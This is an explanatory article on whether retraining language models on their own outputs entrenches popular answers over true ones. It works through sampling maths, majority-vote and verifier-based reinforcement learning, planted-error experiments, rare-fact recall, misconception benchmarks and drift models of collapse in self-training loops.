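# Popularity and Truth in Language Models Trained on Their Own Output

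## The argument that retraining favours the popular over the true

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text. People wrote nearly all of this text at first, but the web pages that later models learn from now include text written by models. Developers also deliberately train models on their own answers, because good human text is running short and expert labels are expensive. Self-training means training a model on its own outputs or those of an earlier version, or on rewards computed from such outputs. A common objection is that self-training strengthens whatever is common, whether or not it is correct, so that widely shared errors become permanent.

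### How a model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Real models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and spread their probability over a whole vocabulary. To write, the computer draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next word. It answers questions the same way. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a good model puts high probability on "Charles", and after "Charles" on "Darwin". Because each draw is random, a model can answer the same question differently on different tries, so we can speak of how often it gives each answer.

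A setting called temperature changes how adventurous the draws are. If $z(w)$ is the raw score that the model computes for word $w$, then University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives the probability at temperature $T$ as

$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{z(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{z(w')/T}}$$

At $T=1$ this is the distribution the model learned. If the four words above are the whole vocabulary, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "all" from 44% to 58% and reduces "that" from 8% to 2%. At a temperature of 2, "all" is at 35% and "that" is at 15%. The words keep the same order of probability at every temperature. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word.

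### Imitation and reward

The older of the two main ways to train a language model is imitation. The model computes probabilities for the next word of a real text, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers) to make the actual next word more probable. The usual penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual word. The penalty is 0.82 when $p$ is 0.44 and 2.53 when $p$ is 0.08. Over many examples, a model gets the lowest total penalty when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Training this way on a very large body of text is called pretraining. The procedure is the same whoever wrote the text, so it runs just as well on text that a model wrote.

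Reinforcement learning needs no text to copy. The model, which the literature here calls the policy, produces several outputs, something assigns each a number, the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more probable. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big]$$

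Here $x$ is the question, $y$ an output, $\pi$ the policy and $r$ the reward. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the one that training started from. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is.

One popular algorithm, GRPO, scores each output relative to others in its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two answers out of eight earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, the two score about +1.7 and the six about −0.6, so training raises the probability of the two and lowers that of the six. The calculation is the same wherever the rewards come from. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) stress this separation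 between the source of the reward and the optimiser. A reward of 1 might mean that an answer matches a gold label (a reference answer known to be correct), that a program succeeds when run, or that an answer agrees with most of the model's other answers.

### The argument, step by step

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A model learns how often things occur in its training text.
2. Its outputs reflect those frequencies.
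3. Training on the outputs strengthens whatever was already frequent.
4. Nothing in this loop depends on what is true.
5. So errors that many sources share become fixed, and truths that few sources carry fade out.

Several authors have published versions of this argument. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, which presents an economic model of how people choose their sources, Peterson (2024) worries about society as a whole: beliefs common in the training data become more common both in the public mind and in the next round of training data, while "long-tail" ideas disappear from view. A paper by He and colleagues describes a "rich-get-richer" dynamic in models that learn from rewards they generate themselves, and supports the claim with a convergence theorem. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) put the argument most bluntly,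 writing that "voting selects popularity rather than truth" when a model proposes answers, takes a vote among them and then trains on the winner.

The least controversial part of the argument is that models learn what is common in their training text. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) reports a "common token bias" in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. When the correct answer to a factual question was a rare name, GPT-3 often gave a common one instead, such as "America". *Truthful AI* (2021) quotes the same model asserting that humans typically use 10% of their brain. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test made of questions that many people get wrong, calls such errors "imitative falsehoods" and warns that making models larger would not be enough to fix them. These models are old, and their scores tell us little about current ones, but the mechanism is not specific to them. It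 also does not explain every error. In one example from *TruthfulQA*, GPT-3 gives the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643, a mistake that is probably not common in its training text.

The claim that nothing in the loop depends on truth is more disputed. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told Patel that for language models "There's no ground truth". He said they learn what a person would say, and ordinary use gives them no signal about what the right thing to say would have been. Patel objected that a model's prediction of the next word is corrected whenever the text turns out differently. That seems right, since human text is outside the model, and He and colleagues count predicting it among the external sources of reward. But this corrects only the model's estimate of what people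 write, and the correction disappears once the model supplies the text itself. Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survival is the Only Reward* that a system that generates its own training data has no built-in way to tell good data from bad, so the selection has to come from outside. They also reject using a second model as the judge, since two models can drift into rewarding each other.

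Patel's other objection was that reinforcement learning applied to a language model had already produced gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton agreed that a model can have a real goal in mathematics, but argued that the physical world is different because its consequences have to be learned from experience. So they disagreed partly about which subjects have a usable way to check answers.

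Retraining a model on its own output makes frequent answers more frequent only if something other than imitation exaggerates their share. Imitation aims to reproduce frequencies, so if a model gives some answer half the time, and its successor learns from a faithful sample of those answers, there is no reason to expect that answer's share to rise. The exaggeration has to come from something else, such as a low sampling temperature, a filter, a reward, or a leaning in the model that does not come from the data. Much of the disagreement about self-training comes from people who have different training loops in mind.

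The conclusion also requires the common answer to be wrong, and often it is right. *Truthful AI* itself grants that imitating people makes a model "somewhat" truthful by default, and a loop that entrenches common errors would entrench common truths just as firmly. He and colleagues call the process sharpening, meaning that probability moves toward answers that are already the most probable. They find that it helps where the model's initial confidence matches correctness and harms where it doesn't. Liao and colleagues found that on mathematics tests, the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use self-training on questions nobody has answered yet.

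Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, extend the worry to human text itself. In a thought experiment, they suggest that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem through spirits, while one trained on thought from 300 years ago might explain it through Newtonian mechanics. In their account, people got past each stage by running experiments and revising their principles, and an agent without this contact with the world becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

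### Three things called popular

Peterson's "popular" beliefs and the "popularity" that Liao and colleagues write about are different things, but people making the argument tend to conflate them. "Popular" can describe a claim that appears often in the training text, an answer that appears often when a model is sampled repeatedly on one question (the most frequent is the majority answer), or something that many people believe or cite.

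*Language Models* (2023), an introduction for general readers, uses the claim that vaccines cause autism to show how a model can pick up a falsehood. The claim is common in text, partly because so many people have written to refute it. Doctors overwhelmingly reject it, though some of the public believes it. A model that has learned from the refutations may answer "no" in every sample, so a claim can be common in the training text and absent from the model's answers. GPT-3's "America" is a different case, because the word is common in English but hardly any text gives it as the answer to the question that was asked.

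Programming gives cleaner cases, because the truth is easy to look up. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) studies a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and a handful of false beliefs about code, where "belief" means a consistent way of answering. Python's `round` function rounds halves to the nearest even number, so `round(2.5)` returns 2. One of the false beliefs is that it rounds halves away from zero, as many people learned at school, and returns 3. Both rules give 4 for `round(3.5)`, so plenty of examples would never expose the mistake. Another false belief is that "the k-th smallest" counts from zero, so a model that holds it returns the fourth-smallest item when asked for the third. That could easily be the model's majority answer, though hardly anyone would read the phrase that way.

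The three kinds of popularity reinforce one another. A claim that a model often repeats may spread to the web, then to people's beliefs, and then to the next training set, which is the loop Peterson has in mind. But evidence about one kind is not automatically evidence about the others. If an experiment shows that training raises the probability of the answer a model already gives most often, it does not follow that training would do the same for a scientific consensus.

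### One question, three answers, four loops

Suppose someone puts a question to a model many times, and it answers A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. B is true. Two standard measures describe this situation very differently. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Maj@k is the accuracy of the majority among k samples. (Test scores average either one over many questions.) For independent samples with a chance $p$ of being correct,

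$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.3$, pass@1 is 30% and pass@10 is already 97%. Majority voting, however, becomes less accurate with more samples. Maj@1 is also 30%, but maj@3 is just under 28% if ties are broken at random. With 64 samples, the number Liao and colleagues draw for each vote, the correct answer, B, almost always appears but wins less than 4% of the time.

*RESTRAIN* (2025), which proposes a training method for this situation, plotted both quantities on real training questions. As the winning answer received fewer votes, the chance that it was correct fell almost in a straight line, but the 32 samples often still included a correct answer. At very low agreement, the chance that they included one also dropped steeply.

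Pass@k also helps to show whether training has taught a model anything new or only made it more reliable at what it could already do. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of self-improvement methods, found that the starting model could already solve, given enough tries, every problem that self-trained models newly solved on a single try. The paper warns that only nine problems really test this finding, because its selection had left out most of the cases that could have contradicted it. A comparison on problems that the starting model rarely or never solved is more informative. In each run, training on an outside teacher's answers brought 8 to 11 of these problems within reach, while self-training brought between none and 2.

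What happens to B's 30% depends on which loop the model goes through. Four kinds cover most of the research.

| Loop | What the next round of training uses | What can favour an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered output | Everything the model writes | Chance, and any leaning in the model itself |
| Likelihood filter | Only the generated text that the model finds most probable | The model's own probabilities |
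| Majority-vote reward | A reward of 1 for samples that match the majority answer, 0 for the rest | The vote among the model's samples |
| External check | Samples that a verifier passes, or rewards from it | Something outside the model |

Researchers first described model collapse in the unfiltered loop, where the model loses rare material and later most of its variety. Liao and colleagues set out to repair majority-vote reward, usually called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because the model trains on the questions it has to answer, without their solutions. In the example, this method rewards A.

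A verifier is a check that does not depend on the model's own opinion, such as running code or checking a formal proof. In practice, some verifiers are only partly independent. In the system of Liao and colleagues, a Python interpreter does the checking, but a language model first translates each solution into the program that the interpreter runs, and translation errors can go undetected. A fully external check can also fail to test the belief in question. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* avoids code writing as its exercise for this reason. If the reference solution and the model's program both call `round`, their outputs match regardless of which rounding rule the model would have stated, so the check does not expose a false belief about the rule.

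## What a model learns when its training text disagrees

A self-training loop starts from a model that already has preferences, learned from text that often contradicts itself. If ordinary training favoured true claims over false ones that are just as common, truth would have an advantage before the loop began. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) looked for this advantage by training models from scratch on mathematics texts with planted errors.

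### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

Each of the main training sets contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. Every problem appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one set, the wrong solutions contain random errors, such as simplifying $6x+15-4x$ to $2x+11$ instead of $2x+15$. In another, the wrong solutions follow a single false rule for each type of problem, such as $a(b+c) = ab+c$.

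To find out which solution a model prefers, Krestnikov computes the correct solution's share of the probability:

$$s = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of the correct solution, and $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the probabilities of the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could have written for the problem. For the random slips, there are about 12 of these per problem on average. Half of the solutions in the training text are correct, so a model that only reproduces frequencies scores exactly 50%, whether a problem has four possible errors or 35.

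The largest model in this experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution a share of 59.0% against random slips. The share was 48.8% against a consistent false rule, which shows no preference for the truth. The small shortfall below 50% is mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average. A shorter text tends to have a higher probability because its probability is a product of fewer factors. The last column of the table includes only problems where both solutions have the same length.

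| Parameters | Share against random slips | Pairs won against random slips | Share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 49.3% |

The smaller models' low shares probably reflect weak arithmetic rather than a preference for errors. When Krestnikov trained a model of the smallest size on similar problems with no errors, it still put about 36% of its probability on wrong solutions it had never seen. On a second corpus, in which each problem appears only once, with either a right or a wrong solution, models preferred correct solutions from 12 million parameters upwards, and the share was 59.4% at 86 million.

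Models lean modestly toward correct answers in a way that frequency does not explain, but this leaning disappears when the errors are consistent. It is a learner's bias, meaning a leaning that does not come from the current round's training data, and here it happens to favour the truth.

### Why comparing two answers misleads

Earlier research on contradictory training data usually compared the correct answer with one wrong answer and counted how often the model gave the correct one a higher probability. This test exaggerates the model's preference for correct answers whenever a problem has several possible wrong answers. Suppose a problem has 12 equally likely wrong answers, and a model has learned only that half of the answers are correct. It gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer about 4.2%. When the correct answer is compared with any one wrong answer, it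 has 92% of their combined probability. The model would therefore get a perfect score on the test without preferring correct answers.

In the 86-million-parameter model, the advantage over chance is 37 points on the pairwise test and 9 points when measured by the share. At the smaller sizes, only one of the two measures shows an advantage.

Splitting the wrong answers in this way is an artefact when measuring a model's preferences, but it does affect which answers the model gives. With greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random slips and 35.5% after training on consistent false rules. The same gap appeared at model sizes where the share showed no preference. Random slips spread probability over many wrong answers, so the correct answer can rank first without becoming more probable. The same thing should happen in a majority vote.

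The results are similar when wrong solutions outnumber correct ones. With four random slips for every correct solution, frequency alone would give the correct one a probability of 20%, but the model with 86 million parameters gave it about 36%. A consistent false rule does much better than random slips. When the false rule made up 60% of the texts, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% of the texts, it did so in 90% of pairs. These rates don't show that training exaggerated the majority's share, because a model that gave the false solution a probability of exactly 60% on every problem would prefer it in every pair.

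### The compression explanation, and why Krestnikov withdrew it

The paper's title comes from an earlier explanation based on compression. The training penalty $-\log p$, with the logarithm in base 2, is also the number of bits an ideal compression program would need to store a word to which the model gives probability $p$. A model that predicts text well can therefore compress it well. Correct mathematics compresses into a few rules, while random errors have to be stored one by one. On this account, training favours the truth over random errors because the truth takes fewer bits to store, but it doesn't favour the truth over a consistent false rule, which takes just as few.

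If that were right, more complicated systems of error should lose more probability. Krestnikov first tested this by increasing the number of false rules and choosing one at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, and the first version of the paper took this as its main evidence. But the share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the jump came entirely from splitting the wrong answers in two.

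The second test kept to one deterministic rule and made it longer. The false result of a multiplication was

$$a\cdot b + T[\,|a| \bmod L\,]$$

where $T$ is a fixed table of $L$ numbers that a model has to memorise to follow the rule. As $L$ grew from 1 to 64, the correct solution's share against the single wrong answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% at 86 million parameters. Against all the wrong answers that the table could produce, it went from 55.6% to 51.3%. A model that has not memorised the table spreads its probability over many wrong answers, and the narrower measure credits the correct answer with the difference. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that preference depends on how compressible the errors are and kept compression only as a possible interpretation.

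With $L=1$ the rule is completely consistent because it adds the same number every time, yet the correct solution was above 50% at every model size. This rule spoils only the first multiplication and leaves the later steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference. So it would be too strong to say that models never filter out a consistent falsehood.

The last experiment varied whether a model could predict the next error. The wrong answers again added a number from a table, which now always had ten entries, but a different feature of the problem selected the entry. In the easiest version, the last digit of one visible number selected it. Krestnikov ran this version on larger models. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 43.4%, compared with 54.9% against random errors. At 3.08 billion, the figures were 43.7% and 56.6%. When the choice depended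 on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the correct answer's share was just under 50%.

Even when the error was learnable, the correct answer had 65% of the probability in a direct comparison with the wrong answer that the corpus used. Overall, the 474-million-parameter model put very roughly 43% on the correct answer, 23% on that wrong answer and a third on other wrong answers. This split could reflect a shift toward the false system or just greater uncertainty in the model's arithmetic, and the saved results aren't enough to tell which.

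All of these models are far smaller than commercial ones, and most of the evidence is formal mathematics. One check used Wikipedia paragraphs in which a program had replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in 46% to 49% of pairs. This case is the most relevant to popular misconceptions, which are usually consistent claims that many people repeat in the same form. For example, the schoolroom rule that `round(2.5)` gives 3 is false, but it is a single rule that a model can learn perfectly well.

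### Rare facts

Krestnikov deliberately kept the frequencies equal. On the web they are extremely unequal, and models learn rare facts less well as a result. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) trace part of this problem to the training procedure in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. Each appearance of a fact adjusts the parameters a little, so the expected adjustment is proportional to how often the fact appears, and later adjustments from more common material can overwrite it. When the correct continuation is a rare name, a generic guess may also receive a lower penalty on average.

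The strongest models probably contain rare facts that models were once assumed to lack. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated storage from recall. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can usually reproduce it when given the passage that preceded it in the original text. To count the fact as known, it also requires the model to correctly answer four questions that vary the wording and ask about the fact in both directions (where did Oasis play their first show, and which band first played at the Boardwalk club?).

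Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning before answering added 11 points for popular facts and 20 for rare ones. Frequency evidently affects how easily a model can recall a fact as well as whether it encodes it, and reasoning can reduce some of the disadvantage for rare facts without any new information.

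Wikipedia's less visited pages are still fairly prominent compared with most of what people know. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on more obscure material, using 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and asking about them in Arabic and English. They counted a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the model's eight answers were correct. By that standard, the models did not know 67% to 93% of the facts, depending on the model and the language. Reasoning helped little, raising the share of facts that the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 knew in Arabic from 6.5% to 9.0%.

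The two studies are compatible, because the second used smaller models and more obscure facts, but they have different implications for self-training. If a model answers a rare question correctly one time in five, a good filter can select correct answers from its samples. For the facts that Aijaz and colleagues class as unknown, the correct answer was absent from all eight samples in 91% to 98% of cases, so neither a vote nor a filter could have selected it.

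The models also tended to miss the same facts. For any two models from different families, the facts unknown to both made up 75% to 91% of the facts unknown to at least one. Much of this overlap is inevitable when both lists are so long, but it was larger than chance in every pair. A second model therefore often can't fill the first one's gaps. The two may still give different wrong answers, though, and shared errors in reinforcement learning depend on whether the wrong answers match.

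### Familiar names and probable sentences

How often something appears in the training text also affects how important a model rates it. Researchers can rarely check this directly, since most companies keep their training data secret, but the data of the OLMo models is public. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) searched all 7.4 trillion tokens of that data for the names of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. They then presented these to the models in pairs, asked three times which of the two was more popular, and turned the answers into a ranking.

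For the model with 32 billion parameters, the rank correlation between its judgments and the counts in the training text was 0.795, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Wikipedia page views correlated slightly less with the counts, at 0.755. The paper concludes that a model's training text shapes its judgments of popularity more than real-world popularity does.

The overall correlation is high partly because Mozafari and colleagues took only the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent names of each type from a larger sample, and these extremes are easy to tell apart. The correlation was 0.308 among the rare names alone and 0.509 among the frequent ones. Both figures were higher than those for page views (0.101 and 0.408), so the connection is real but considerably weaker than the overall correlation. The study also covered only names. It did not test whether models believe claims that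 they have read more often, or how they treat highly cited papers.

In the cases above, frequency is at least some evidence about the right answer. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses tasks where it is no evidence, because the instructions fully determine the answer. When GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had to decode a cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, it got 51% right if the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% if it was an improbable string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, it got 97% right if the answer was probable and 53% if it was improbable.

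In one example, GPT-4 had to decode the message "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher that shifts each letter by 12 places. It produced a well-formed but wrong sentence, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It decoded the same message correctly when the shift was 13, a version of the cipher that is more than 100 times as common on the internet.

A year later the same team repeated some of the tests with o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 was much better at rare versions of tasks, and often did as well on them as on the common versions. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, and it used more tokens when the answer was improbable. Models have improved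 greatly since o1, and one that can run code could decode the cipher exactly, so these percentages are out of date. However, they show that reinforcement learning on reasoning can reduce the bias toward probable wording without removing it.

### Common misconceptions

In 2021, larger models did worse on TruthfulQA, the first prominent test of common misconceptions, apparently because they had learned the errors in their training text more thoroughly. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the test's creators, reports that the most capable models now tend to score highest. The creators judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they tried, was probably close to human performance on a new version of the test with one true and one false answer per question.

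Larger models now seem to do better on the test even straight after pretraining, though the test's creators are less sure how far this holds for open-ended answers. Post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to be a useful assistant, also seems to add a large improvement. At the same level of general ability, chat models score well above models that have only been pretrained. A developer can therefore change what a model says about a common misconception without changing how often the misconception appears on the web.

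Scores on TruthfulQA need some caution, because the wording of the answers can reveal which one is true. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, found that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The new version is better but still has this problem. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, got 68.9% on it, where guessing gives 50%, using six surface features such as the number of negations and the length of the answer. Negations are a clue because the test is about myths, so the true answer is often some form of "no".

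Tests on particular subjects give mixed results. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) tested models on 50 popular myths, such as the belief that handwriting reveals personality. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 accepted 8% of them and GPT-4o accepted 24%, while two human samples in an earlier study accepted 63% and 51%. But every statement in the set counts as false, so a model that tends to answer "false" would score well even if it couldn't tell myths from facts.

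The models' answers also depended on what else was in the prompt. They accepted more myths when the user claimed to believe them. When Koopman and Zuccon supplied a passage written by a language model to argue for each myth, Gemini's acceptance rate rose from 8% to 51%, though Llama 4's stayed low, at 4%. With passages arguing against the myths, the rate fell to zero for every model except GPT-4o, which still accepted 8%. Most of these models could evidently produce both the myth and its refutation, and the prompt influenced which one they gave.

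*When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) tested myths about autism and found the opposite of Koopman and Zuccon's main result. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini had error rates of 41.6%, 44.1% and 48.7%, all higher than the human average. The models did better than people on myths that the scientific literature has widely debunked, such as the claim that screen use causes autism. But they did worse on social myths, such as the claim that autistic people have no empathy, which only 15% of the participants believed. About a fifth of the participants were close to someone with autism, and such experience may be scarce in text.

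Both results would make sense if models follow the balance of assertions and refutations in their training text. People have often refuted psychology's most famous myths, and may have refuted a prejudice about empathy less often. But nobody has counted the refutations in these models' training text, and Koopman and Zuccon say they can't tell whether this balance is the reason.

### From frequencies in text to answers in samples

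The model in the earlier example answers A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, where B is true. We can't infer from these numbers that half of the relevant training text gave A as the answer. The model may have encoded B but have trouble recalling it, in which case reasoning before answering could raise B's share without retraining. A might be the more familiar name or the more probable wording. Post-training may also have changed the shares, and a question that presupposes A could change them again.

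The correct answer can still be the most common one when most of the text is wrong. Suppose that 70% of the text on some question is wrong, and a model reproduces the frequencies exactly. If the errors are ten unrelated slips at 7% each, the model gives the correct answer most often, at 30%, and the modest preference for correct answers over random errors that Krestnikov measured would raise that share. If the whole 70% repeats one consistent mistake, the model gives that mistake more than twice as often as the correct answer, and training on the text does little or nothing to favor the correct answer.

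## Retraining on unfiltered output

The simplest self-training loop has no filter, vote or check. A developer trains a model on human text, samples new text from it at temperature 1, trains the next model on that sample, and repeats the last two steps. In the strictest version, each new model is trained only on the previous model's output. Milder versions mix in some human text or keep the text from all earlier rounds. Because the models only imitate, the loop is a good test of whether imitation alone favours what is common.

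### How rare words disappear

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, works out what happens to word frequencies when the model is as simple as possible and knows only how often each word occurs. Let $\mu_t$ be the frequency of some word in round $t$. In each round, $M$ newly sampled words replace a fraction $\alpha$ of the text, and $K_t$ of them happen to be the word in question. Its new frequency is

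$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\mu_t + \alpha\,\frac{K_t}{M}$$

The count $K_t$ behaves like the number of heads in $M$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\mu_t$. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{t+1}\mid\mu_t] = \mu_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\mu_{t+1}\mid\mu_t) = \frac{\alpha^2\mu_t(1-\mu_t)}{M}$$

The word's frequency therefore stays the same on average. If the new text replaces all of the old ($\alpha = 1$), the variance is $\mu(1-\mu)/M$, and the word disappears with probability $(1-\mu)^M$. This is the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model in population genetics of drift, the random change that makes gene variants spread or die out.

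Rare words can disappear even though their expected frequency stays the same. Suppose a large corpus contains 100 words that each occur once. On average, each will also occur once in the next round, but about 37 of them won't occur at all. They can't come back, because a model that only counts words gives a missing word a probability of zero. After twelve rounds, about 14 of the 100 words remain, each occurring about seven times on average, so the total number of occurrences is still about 100.

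Common words are much less likely to disappear than rare ones, even though no step in the loop selects for them. A word that occurs ten times has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of disappearing in the next round.

Drift is slower when the sample is larger or when some of the old text is kept. If new text replaces only half of the old, the variance is a quarter as large, and a word that is missing from the new batch survives in the old half. With unlimited text, the random changes disappear.

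Phrases are more fragile than words. Riis also ran the loop on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Once a pair of words has disappeared from the text, the model has to predict from a single word instead, so distinctive phrasing gives way to generic phrasing. Here common forms do gain something beyond luck, because they also fill the gaps that rare ones leave. (Riis has a second theorem for loops in which something selects the text.)

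### What happens to answer B

The same mathematics applies to answers. In the earlier example (A 50%, B 30%, C 20%, with B true), suppose each new model learns from $n$ answers sampled from the previous one. With 100 answers, the standard deviation of B's share after one round is 4.6 percentage points, so the share could easily be 26% or 34%. The expected share remains 30% in every round.

The shares keep changing at random until only one answer is left. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that this always happens when a model trains only on its predecessor's output, and that each answer's probability of being the one left equals its starting share. For B, that probability is 0.30. Its final share is either 100% or zero and must average 30%, so it must be 100% in 30% of cases.

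How long this takes depends on the number of samples. The probability that two sampled answers differ is 0.62 at the start, and Seddik and colleagues' formula gives its expected value after $m$ rounds as

$$0.62\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^m$$

With 100 answers per round, this variety halves in 69 rounds, and their lower bound on the average time until one answer is left is 93 rounds. With 10 answers per round, the bound is about 9 rounds. Their simulations suggest the time grows roughly in proportion to $n$.

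If 1,000 questions all start with these shares and drift independently, the model ends up giving only A on about 500 of them, only B on about 300 and only C on about 200. Its accuracy on a single try is still 30%. But pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten samples is correct, falls from 97% to 30%. The accuracy of a majority vote with many samples rises from almost zero to 30%, because B, the correct answer, is now the majority answer on about 300 of the questions. In a real model, the questions would not drift fully independently, because all the answers depend on the same parameters.

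So in this loop, model collapse is a loss of variety, and average accuracy stays the same. A developer who later used a verifier to pick out correct answers would no longer find any on 70% of the questions. But the loop would not make the most popular answer more popular on average. A wins more often than B only because it started with a larger share.

### Drift in trained models

Real language models do more than count words, so it isn't obvious that any of this applies to them. The most direct test is in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026), which follows chains of models trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*. The main experiments use a trigram model because it is easy to count exactly what such a model has learned. The first model in each chain learns from 30,000 words and punctuation marks of one of the books, and each later model learns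 from a text of the same length that the previous model wrote in whole or in part.

Le measures rare-word coverage, which is the share of words outside the 1,000 most frequent that appear in the training text, divided by the share that appeared at the start. To predict it, Le draws words at random from a table of word counts instead of from the trained model. The prediction has no adjustable parameters. The table below gives the results for Darwin after twelve generations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty $-\log p$ on human text that the model has not seen, so higher perplexity means worse predictions.

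| Training text in each generation | Rare-word coverage | Predicted from drift | Perplexity, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the previous model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 7.7 times |
| 10% fresh human text | 0.49 | 0.49 | 2.8 times |
| 30% fresh human text | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.6 times |
| 50% fresh human text | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.3 times |
| All earlier text kept | 1.00 | not tested | 1.3 times |

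The results for Melville are nearly the same, with coverage of 0.18 when there is no fresh text. For both books and all the conditions Le predicted, the prediction was off by at most 0.028 in any generation. For this kind of model, drift accounts for practically all of the loss of rare words.

Drift still degrades the writing. By the twelfth generation, the Darwin model produced text such as "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept." Each word comes from Darwin, but the grammar has mostly disappeared. Average frequencies can stay the same while the model becomes much worse at predicting human text.

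A modest amount of fresh data (new text from outside the loop) helps more than one might expect. Fresh text making up a tenth of the corpus contains only 15% of the rare words by itself, and training without fresh text leaves 20%, yet the two together keep 49%. This is because later models copy each fresh word for several generations before it disappears. In Le's formula, the share $q$ of rare words that the chain holds follows

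$$q_{t+1} = \phi + (1-\phi)\,\sigma\, q_t$$

where $\phi$ is the share that the fresh text supplies and $\sigma$ is the chance that copying preserves a word. With $\phi = 0.15$, a $\sigma$ of about 0.82 would make the coverage level off at 0.49.

Keeping all earlier text, which researchers call accumulation, also stops the loss. Coverage is 1.00 almost by definition, because it counts words in the training text, which still includes the original text. Perplexity is more informative. It rose by a factor of only 1.3 for Darwin and 1.4 for Melville, so accumulation protected the model as well as its training text.

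Le then repeated the experiment with OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model. In each generation, Le started again from the original pretrained model and trained it further on text from the previous generation. After ten generations without fresh text, coverage was 0.59, far above the 0.33 predicted from drift, although the first copy had lost slightly more than predicted. The pretrained model can probably still produce many rare words that are missing from the current text, and so puts them back. Drift can't remove these words from the pretrained model because every generation starts from the same original.

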